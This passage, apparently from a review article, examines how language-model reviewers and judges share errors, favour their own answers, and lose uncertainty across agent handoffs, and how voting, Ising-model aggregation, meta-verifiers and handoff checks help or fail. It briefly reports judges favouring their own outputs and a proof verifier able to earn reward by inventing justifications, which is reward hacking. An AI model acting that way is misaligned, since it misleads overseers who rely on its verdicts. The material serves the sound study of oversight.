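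Models' forecasting errors can be highly correlated even when the models aren't making the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But an error in this kind of forecast is the gap between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both rightly put coin tosses near 50% will have almost perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. The human figures also come from other research, so the comparison is loose.

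Overlap between models' errors also matters outside review chains. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were necessarily errors.

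In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person. Firms did worst at finding the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best when they used the developers' latest models, even though these made more similar errors than models picked at random. Here accuracy mattered more than diversity, so a low error correlation isn't enough reason to choose a weaker reviewer.

### Correcting for accuracy

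Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to remove this effect. It has the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and each question has *m* options, it is

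*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1).

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts and 1 means complete agreement.

CAPA also uses the probabilities that models assign to the options, when these are available. Observed agreement is then the chance that two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives the first of two options 51% and another gives it 49%, their observed agreement is about half, which seems right for two models that are both unsure.

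Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy. If that trend holds, as models' mistakes become harder for people to spot, other models will also become less likely to catch them.

Faulty answer keys may explain some of the tendency for more accurate models to share more mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that two accurate systems will both appear to err on a mislabeled item, because the key marks their correct answers as wrong. If 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, these items can make up at most 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but up to 60% for one that scores 95%. Faulty keys can't explain most of the overlap on benchmarks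 where models still make many real errors, but they are a good reason to check the key before drawing conclusions from agreement among the best models.

### Judges and answers like their own

Shared mistakes do the most damage when one model checks another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the author won't catch it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84.

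Accuracy explains part of the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it receives, because an accurate model both resembles a capable judge and merits a high score. Controlling for accuracy left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

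Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge's answer was wrong.

Older studies examined whether judges favor their own writing in particular. In a 2024 study of news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues found that models' preference for their own summaries correlated with their ability to recognize them. Later studies used mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers to distinguish a judge's preference for its own correct answers from its preference for its own wrong ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that these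 studies still lacked an important control, because a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a better one may be favoring itself or may find the question too hard to judge.

They reran four earlier studies with this control. On questions where the judge's own answer was inferior, they replaced it with an equally inferior answer from another model and measured how often the judge picked that instead. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge picked its own answer than the replacement. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of the vote, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models'. So self-preference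 exists, mostly in the larger models tested, but it is much smaller than the earlier studies reported.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked each other's answers to medical questions, and every judge favored its own, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Presentation order didn't explain the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges also favored other models from their own family.

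Whether a judge favors its own style or can't detect its own errors makes little difference to a review chain, since both raise its false approval rate on its own work. But the two problems need different remedies, because rewording an answer might hide its author but won't give the judge knowledge it lacks.

### Is it only shared difficulty?

If some questions are hard for every model, models will fail together even if they have nothing else in common. This objection, which Eckhardt and Lee would have recognized, applies to all these measurements. CAPA corrects for each model's overall accuracy, but not for how hard each question is.

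Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper, tried to remove difficulty with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The model predicts that a test-taker with ability θ will answer question *i* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ))),

where *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty and *a*ᵢ is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The residual is the gap between this prediction and what actually happened. Over 27,842 questions and a pool of 395 language models, the median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation between two models' residuals was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the overlap is consistent with shared difficulty.

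The two numbers are on different scales, so they can't be used to calculate what percentage of the overlap the adjustment explained. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to qualify. In a separate panel of ten systems that answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between model families.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is a stronger source for the objection. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan added question difficulty to the baseline for the same two leaderboards, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

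But they don't conclude that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If ten models all learned the same false claim from the same web page, they would all miss the question about it. The method would then class the question as very hard and predict that every model would miss it, so the residuals would be about zero. A near-zero average correlation is almost guaranteed, because fitting a separate difficulty to each question makes the residuals on that question add up to roughly zero across the models in the fit. If some pairs of models then have positive residual correlations, others must have negative ones to balance them, whatever caused the errors.

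Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with a case where they knew the answer. They trained 40 random forests, a standard kind of prediction program, to guess whether people earned more than $50,000. Random forests all work in much the same way, so they should make similar mistakes. When the team estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests appeared uncorrelated. The correlation among them showed up as the team added other kinds of model to the pool. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on the HELM benchmark. The team also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

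On HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all so similar that their shared faults didn't show. On Hugging Face's more varied leaderboard, they used a richer statistical model and found two clusters, which matched who had built the models and how, not the subjects the models were good at. Question difficulty doesn't easily explain that pattern. Goel and colleagues also argued that difficulty wasn't a major factor in their capability trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. This is weaker evidence, because the issue is how much difficulty varies between questions, not just whether models give more similar answers to hard ones.

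Better evidence comes from how models are wrong, because difficulty alone explains why many of them miss a question but not why they miss it in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option, though at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. They tended to err in the same direction on the same items, whereas difficulty alone would have produced large errors scattered on both sides of the truth. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.60 to 0.69, even after the study limited the influence of extreme items and removed a trend linked to the size of the true answer.

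When different models make the same mistake, it points to shared misconceptions, though a misleading question could produce the same pattern without any common training. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models, such as how often people with no access to AI get each question wrong and which wrong answers they choose.

### What shared difficulty does to confidence

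People who run a review chain mostly don't need to settle that dispute, though people studying whether AI developers are converging do. Shared difficulty inflates joint confidence just as shared training does, unless the pipeline can identify which items are hard.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts from the policy assistant, half are about employees and half are about contractors, and 80% of each half are sound. Two reviewers each approve 90% of the sound drafts. Each also approves 5% of the flawed drafts about employees and 55% of the flawed drafts about contractors, or 30% of flawed drafts overall. Within each half, the reviewers' errors are independent.

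| Both reviewers approve | Sound | Flawed | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee questions | 324 | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Contractor questions | 324 | 30.25 | 91.5% |
| All questions | 648 | 30.5 | 95.5% |
| Predicted from average rates | 648 | 18 | 97.3% |

A pipeline that uses the topic and each reviewer's record on it can correctly report 99.9% or 91.5%, depending on the topic. One that uses only the average rates will report 97.3% for everything, which is too high overall and much too high for contractors. The error also grows with the size of the panel. After five approvals, the average rates imply that about 0.1% of the approved drafts are flawed, when the true share is about 1%. An item-response adjustment would correctly attribute this whole gap to difficulty, but contractors would still get the bad answers.

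A low residual correlation on ordinary questions does not protect against a bad input that reaches every reviewer. In a separate experiment, Zinner gave models instructions that conflicted severely in meaning, and their joint failures rose 4.3-fold.

### Choosing a different kind of reviewer

The usual precaution is to take the second reviewer from another company. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that helps to estimate what this is worth. If two reviewers have false approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors on flawed items have correlation ρ, the share of flawed items that both approve is

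*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The policy example's ρ of about 0.30 is realistic. The team tested pairs of 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

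Suppose two reviewers each approve 20% of flawed items and their correlation is 0.36. By the formula, both approve 9.8% of flawed items. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that rate to 8.2%. Reducing each reviewer's false approval rate to 15%, at the original correlation, lowers it to 6.8%.

Other studies also found that a model's vendor is a weak predictor of which models share its mistakes. Chen found only slightly higher error correlations within families than between them, and Zinner's clusters of models that failed together had almost no relation to who developed them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor in how models write. Texts with similar structure compress well together, so they collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better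 two models' texts compress together than apart, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters.

They then counted identical wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, using the other models' answers to adjust for tempting wrong options. Pairs of models with less similar writing shared fewer mistakes on all ten, even when their accuracy and the meaning of their answers were comparable. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. But five-model panels chosen for their differences in writing gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels, and choosing them required no labeled data from the task itself. Because the baseline comes from the other models, this method can identify pairs that share fewer mistakes than usual, but it can't measure mistakes that all the models share.

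## What extra model reviewers add

### Nine judges, about two votes

If models share many of their mistakes, a panel of them should be less accurate than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, measures how much less. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers the standard language task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the most common label among 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The 1,000 test items were drawn equally from those with high, medium and low annotator agreement.

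The nine judges were right on 67.5% of the items on average, and the best, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0%, two more items in a thousand than Qwen3-32B alone. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine had an effective number of 2.18 independent judges.

Kohli estimated how accurate the majority vote would have been if the judges had been independent. For each correct label, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each possible label, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators. Kohli then used these rates to simulate nine independent votes per item, 10,000 times. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real majority. It was also more accurate than the real majority on three other tasks.

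| Task | Effective number | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| More sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Likelier of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge dissented, the majority label was right only 63.1% of the time. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong instead of 9.1%, so a pipeline that assumed independence would have assigned near certainty to 29 wrong labels.

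The obvious remedies didn't help. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, below the 2.09 average for all possible panels of seven, because the most accurate judges again shared more of their mistakes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. They may have reasoned their way to the same wrong conclusions, though the experiment doesn't establish that. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels changed almost nothing. Removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate.

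### How far the result goes

Disagreement among the human annotators measures difficulty independently of the models. It explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items into ten levels of disagreement instead of three. In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. This kept whatever correlation came from human disagreement and removed the rest, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. So human disagreement over the items wasn't the main reason the models failed together. Some items may still be easy for people and hard for every model, and this measure would miss them.

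A more serious objection is that the majority of annotators can be wrong. Kohli deliberately chose many contested items, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. All nine judges missed the same 51 items, but an average of 35% of the annotators had sided with the panel on those, so some of its "errors" are reasonable minority readings. Still, the effective number was only 2.67 on the 179 clear items, and it was lowest on RewardBench, where the answers don't depend on a poll of annotators. The judges also appear to share a real bias toward "contradiction", which they wrongly answered in about half of the 51 cases, although it is the correct label for only a sixth of all items.

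The exact figure of two votes may not apply to other tasks. In all four tasks, judges choose from only two or three labels, so judges that are wrong have few ways to differ. Reviews of code or long reports could overlap less. Several judges are also old, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and newer models may share more or fewer mistakes.

Kohli also estimates that human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models, but this comparison is weak. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100 as if the annotators were interchangeable, without following individual people, so the estimate can't capture habits shared by, say, two colleagues with the same training. The human majority also defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct, and there are no items that everyone got wrong. Both problems probably make people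 look more independent than they are. The implied correlation between people is only about 0.08 to 0.16, so they may well still be more independent than the models, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Panels that beat their best judge

Using a panel of models as a judge became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that several small models from different families judged better than one large model. The panel did better across six datasets, was less biased towards models related to its members, and cost less than a seventh as much. This is consistent with Kohli's result, because a panel can judge better than a particular large model, such as GPT-4, without judging better than its own best member.

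*SynthAVE* is harder to reconcile with it, because there the panel did beat every member. A team at Amazon generated 12,726 product descriptions in four languages, each paired with a claim about one attribute. If the text describes a laptop stand with a "silver finish", the claim that it is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and a claim about its weight can't be judged from the text. Seven models, each with three prompts, classified every claim. The average configuration was right 88.0% of the time and the best 92.1%, while a majority vote of all 21 configurations was right about 95% of the time, even though they had an effective number of only 2.6.

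The answer key, however, is biased toward the panel. The team accepted a label without review whenever the panel agreed with the generator's intended label, which covered 88.9% of the key. An expert reviewed only the disagreements. The team then audited 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, all from cases where the judges had been divided. Extrapolating the audit to the whole set adds about 2 points of hidden errors and lowers the panel's accuracy to roughly 93%. To match the panel, the best single judge would have had to label at least two thirds of those items correctly. That seems unlikely, so the panel was probably still more accurate, but by less than the published 3 points.

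The audit overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels it covered. That is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, still well below the 9.1% in Kohli's data.

Two panels with nearly the same effective number can differ this much because the same pairwise correlation can go with very different majority accuracies, as in the earlier example of 21 reviewers. In Kohli's main test, the majority was wrong on 28% of the items, and voting could not correct those. In the Amazon panel, at least seven of every twelve mistaken votes fell on items that the majority got right, according to the published key. The task was clearer, and some judges were poor enough to make many mistakes that the others didn't share. Individual configurations ranged from 76% to 92% accuracy.

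A panel is therefore most useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best. Finding out requires labeled examples, and without them, a vote protects the team from relying solely on the judge that scored 76%. The panel also can't be too small. In *SynthAVE*, a typical trio of different models scored 91.8%, just below the best single judge. Three prompts to the same model scored only 89.9%, so varying the model helped more than varying the prompt.

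### From counting votes to modeling dependence

A majority vote treats every reviewer alike, which wastes information if some are better than others. When reviewers err independently and the pipeline knows their records, the best rule is a weighted vote. Let α be the share of sound items that a reviewer approves and β the share of flawed items that it rejects. As Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) set out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the reviewer's vote should have the weight

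*w* = log( αβ / ((1 − α)(1 − β)) ).

A reviewer that approves 90% of sound items and rejects 70% of flawed ones gets a weight of 3.0. One with rates of 70% and 60% gets 1.25, so its vote counts for less than half as much. Kohli tried a similar scheme, weighting nine judges by their measured accuracy, but gained only 0.2 points on the main task because the judges were about equally accurate.

Pipelines often have no answer key from which to calculate α and β. Dawid and Skene published a way around this in 1979, and it is still a standard method:

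1. Take the majority verdict on each item as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate each reviewer's α and β by comparing its verdicts with that truth.
3. Use the resulting weights to calculate the probability that each item is sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

If reviewers err independently, one that often disagrees with the rest is probably a bad reviewer. But it may also disagree because the others share an error. Suppose that half of all items are sound, and that reviewers A, B and C rely on the same outdated policy document. They always give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. D and E use other sources, err independently and are each right 90% of the time.

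| Reviewer | Actual accuracy | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 70% | 100% |
| D and E | 90% | 66% |

A, B and C always form the majority, so the provisional truth is whatever they agree on. They match it every time, while D and E match it only 66% of the time. The next round gives A, B and C even more weight, and nothing changes after that. More data wouldn't help, because if reviewers are assumed to be independent, the best explanation for three who never disagree is that all three are accurate. The method ends up assigning almost 100% probability to verdicts that are right 70% of the time. A method that counted A, B and C as one reviewer would be right about 94% of the time.

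Real judges overlap less, so the damage is usually smaller. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene did 1.3 points worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI, 0.8 points better on AlphaNLI, and about the same on the other two tasks.

Balasubramanian and colleagues instead model the dependence directly, with a formula that physicists devised for magnets, the Ising model. Let *v*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* approves an item and 0 if it rejects it. For sound and flawed items separately, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

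exp( Σ *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. Each *h*ⱼ reflects how readily a judge approves, and each *W*ⱼₖ reflects how strongly two judges tend to approve together. The team estimates these numbers from the votes alone, with a more elaborate version of the same back-and-forth procedure. If the pairwise terms are the same for sound and flawed items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights and a threshold that allow for the overlap. If they differ, particular combinations of votes become evidence too.

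In one of their calculations, two of three judges with known track records vote for an answer. Treating the judges as independent gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is right. The true probability is 3.8%, because those two judges rarely vote for it together, and when they do, it is usually wrong. The team chose an extreme case, and this pattern of votes would occur on only about one item in 400.

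They also prove that adding judges may never fix the problem. In their construction, each judge is better than chance and is modestly more likely to reject a flawed item than to approve it. On sound items, the judges almost all vote the same way, usually to approve but sometimes to reject. A method that assumes the judges are independent misclassifies every sound item that they reject together, even with infinitely many judges.

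The Ising models did well in practice. Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same pairwise terms | Ising, separate pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
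| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Kohli argues that when a panel of judges is worth about two independent votes, no weighting scheme can raise that to three. Gains of 7 to 10 points over a weighted vote suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for methods that use the pattern of agreement. But those gains are over other ways of voting, not over the best single judge, which Kohli's panels failed to beat. Some of the improvement probably also comes from correcting a bias toward one verdict that the judges share. About half of the summaries were accurate, so a majority vote that is right only 56% of the time must be giving one verdict far too often, and moving the threshold helps correct this.

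The fitted model can also show where the judges overlap. On the summary task, they were nearly independent on bad summaries and strongly linked on good ones. This is better for a review chain than the reverse, because reviewers can wrongly approve an item together only if it is flawed.

No method that uses only the votes can detect a mistake that every judge makes. The 29 wrong unanimous verdicts in Kohli's data look much like the 290 right ones. But a pipeline with some labeled examples can learn to report 91% confidence for unanimous verdicts instead of 99.98%.

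### Pooling the flaws that reviewers find

A list of specific flaws is more useful to the pipeline than a vote, because one reviewer's finding can stand even if the others missed it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Claude sessions together found 64 (42.7%). Two independent reviewers with the same individual scores as Claude and GPT-5.4 would have found about 96.

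GPT-5.4 may have added more than a second Claude review because it was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors, and a mixed pair of one Claude and one GPT-5.4 review found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Song also couldn't check the Claude records against raw output, and the main comparison used the best of three Claude sessions. Across all the runs, though, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude sessions found 30% to 43%, so the advantage over a second Claude review doesn't depend on that one session.

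Asking the same model to review again in the same conversation worked less well than a single review in a fresh session. The F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted, was 21.7% for the repeated review and 28.6% for the fresh one. In an earlier study, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song attributed the weaker results of repeated review to false alarms that multiply with each round, but Song no longer relies on that study's conclusions.

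Even in the better reviews, only about 30% of the reported flaws matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real flaws that nobody planted, but someone has to check them all.

### Reviews of reviews

A pipeline can give that checking to another model, since confirming a specific flaw should be easier than finding one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a system for mathematical proofs on this principle. They first trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for matching experts' scores. But the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. So they trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward.

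Adding a meta-verifier raised the average rating of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same. The critiques may not have improved either, because the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the same meta-verifier that rated them.

The meta-verifier was more useful as a filter. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times on each one and had the meta-verifier check every critique that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest critiques, the proof got the low score they had given it. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof got full marks. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, and in the last two rounds of training the labels replaced human ones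 entirely.

This process can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a flaw that no verifier reported, so only the first level protects against false approvals. If each run has an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 runs will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the model can't detect that kind of flaw, 64 runs are no better than one. The model seems to have missed few kinds of flaws on competition problems. The proofs that experts graded as complete, including those for 11 of 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam competition, had passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified the real gaps in its incomplete proofs.

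*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) also used the extra level to choose which of a judge's verdicts to keep. GPT-4o-mini's raw verdicts were right 61.7% of the time, and selection improved that by about 16%. The gain applies only to the verdicts that were kept, so the pipeline still needs another way to decide the remaining cases.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy keeps rising with each added level of critique. They had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions. Other participants then read two answers to a question, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, people read two such critiques along with the original answers, and so on. In a second experiment, Qwen models wrote the answers and critiques, and people reviewed only the last step. The table averages two tests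 for the first experiment and four combinations of test and model for the second. Confidence is on a five-point scale.

| What the person did | People's work: accuracy | People's work: confidence | AI's work: accuracy | AI's work: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 57.7% | 3.1 | 39.1% | 2.7 |
| Reviewed two answers | 70.3% | 3.6 | 62.1% | 3.4 |
| Reviewed two critiques | 75.8% | 3.7 | 64.5% | 3.6 |
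| Reviewed two critiques of critiques | 80.5% | 3.9 | 64.1% | 3.5 |

When people reviewed people, accuracy and confidence rose together at every level. The extra labor explains only part of the gain in accuracy. The last level of review was right 80.5% of the time, while a majority vote among separate answers, with about the same total effort, would have been right 71.5% of the time.

When people reviewed AI output, most of the gain came at the first level, where they saw answers better than their own. The second level added about 2 points of accuracy and 0.2 points of confidence, and the third added neither. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations, but only by one to three questions out of 64, and raised it by five questions in the fourth. The experiment therefore found no benefit from a third level and no clear harm. The five-point confidence scale also can't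 show whether confidence was too high, because nobody has defined what probability a rating of 3.6 stands for.

Models reviewing their own chains did worse. In Wen and colleagues' tests on difficult mathematics questions, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique, then to 35.2% and 35.9% with further levels. When both inputs to a review were wrong, Qwen gave the right answer in 1% to 2% of cases at every level. Gemma 2 9B did so in 13.6% of cases at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. When both inputs were right, Gemma kept the right answer 64% of the time at the first level and 93% at the third. Its higher-level reviews were more likely to endorse agreement between their inputs, whether or not the agreed answer was correct.

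These models are small and old and weren't trained as critics, and the proof verifier suggests that trained critics can do much better. But self-review can be lenient in newer work too. In a case from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI checked its own critique of a conference paper, flagged no problems and rated the paper 8. Four people who checked the same critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. This is only one paper, and one of its original reviewers had also given it an 8. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stacking model judges has limited value because they share biases and mostly check whether a judgment is consistent with itself. A consistent critique can still miss the flaw, so a second-level reviewer needs to examine the original work, and preferably evidence that the first reviewer didn't have.

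## How doubt is lost when work is handed on

Later reviewers often receive only a finished result, without the original evidence or the doubts of whoever produced it. Suppose the policy assistant is choosing a search query for the question about the contractor's laptop. It might give its first idea a 95% chance of being the best query and two others 3% and 2%, or it might give the three 36%, 34% and 30%. The search tool accepts one query, so the assistant sends the same text in both cases. These numbers come from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, which uses the term "confidence laundering" for the process by which an uncertain choice turns into a clean result that later parties trust too much.

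The first model assigns probabilities to several options, but the handoff has room for only one, so the model passes on the most likely option and drops the rest. The next model receives a well-formed query or a fluent answer and cannot tell whether the choice was nearly a tie or almost certain. If it then states a confidence, that number may cover only its own part of the work. The chain can therefore be overconfident even if every model in it is well calibrated.

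Examining the query more carefully doesn't help. The query is the same in both cases, so any score that depends only on it must be the same too. The next model may notice that the search returned poor results, but that is new evidence and can't show how close the original choice was.

Doubt can also disappear when a model summarizes what it found. In another of the paper's illustrations, someone asks where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the model reports only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Both statements look complete, so the next model has no indication that the question has two possible answers. People do this too. Intelligence analysts call it "layering" when one assessment builds on another without carrying over its uncertainty.

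In the paper's experiments, every model was less overconfident about upstream work when an uncertainty signal came with it. That supports the basic claim, but overconfidence would also fall if the receiving models became more cautious about everything. To improve a review chain, the signal has to help the next reviewer tell which results to doubt.

### From a false number to an approval

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false figures through a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. Each agent sees only the text from the one before it, so only the first ever sees the company filings. The paper illustrates the path of an error with Boeing's cost of goods sold:

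1. **Number.** The Researcher extracts figures from the filings. The true cost is $63.1 billion, but its notes give $71.2 billion. Anyone with the filing could catch this by looking up one line.
2. **Ratio.** The Analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. Checking this takes two figures and a calculation.
3. **Narrative.** The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, so the false number now has an explanation.
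4. **Approval.** The Reviewer can check only whether the report is consistent with itself. It is, and the Reviewer approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

By the example's numbers, costs were about $65.7 billion the year before, so the Writer explained a rise in costs when the true figure would have shown a 4% fall.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's notes on 140 questions about real filings. They changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims at each stage without knowing the correct figures, and a simple program compared the text with those figures.

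| Text examined | GPT-4o detected | Program detected | At least one detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the Analyst turned numbers into ratios. By the end, neither method detected 82 of the 346 errors.

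Better judges detected more of the errors in the Researcher's notes, ranging from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All the models found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, probably because a large company's costs can be 15% too high and still look normal. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen would detect only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they didn't test this.

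Some of the decline in detection may be harmless. The percentages are out of all 346 errors at every stage, so an error that the Writer left out would count as undetected. In a later run without any checks, 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report. The paper gives no false alarm rate for GPT-4o, so it's unclear how useful its warnings would be.

The experiment also doesn't directly test confidence laundering. Singh and Pawar planted the errors after the Researcher had finished, so the Researcher had no doubts about them to pass on. The chain instead lost the means of checking the figure. That calls for a different remedy, such as a link to the filing, which could have exposed these errors when even a perfect record of the Researcher's confidence would not have.

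### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then rebuilt the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it with no checks, with one check at the end, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. For each check, a program compared the numbers in the text with the correct values. At the handoffs, it marked wrong numbers and passed corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
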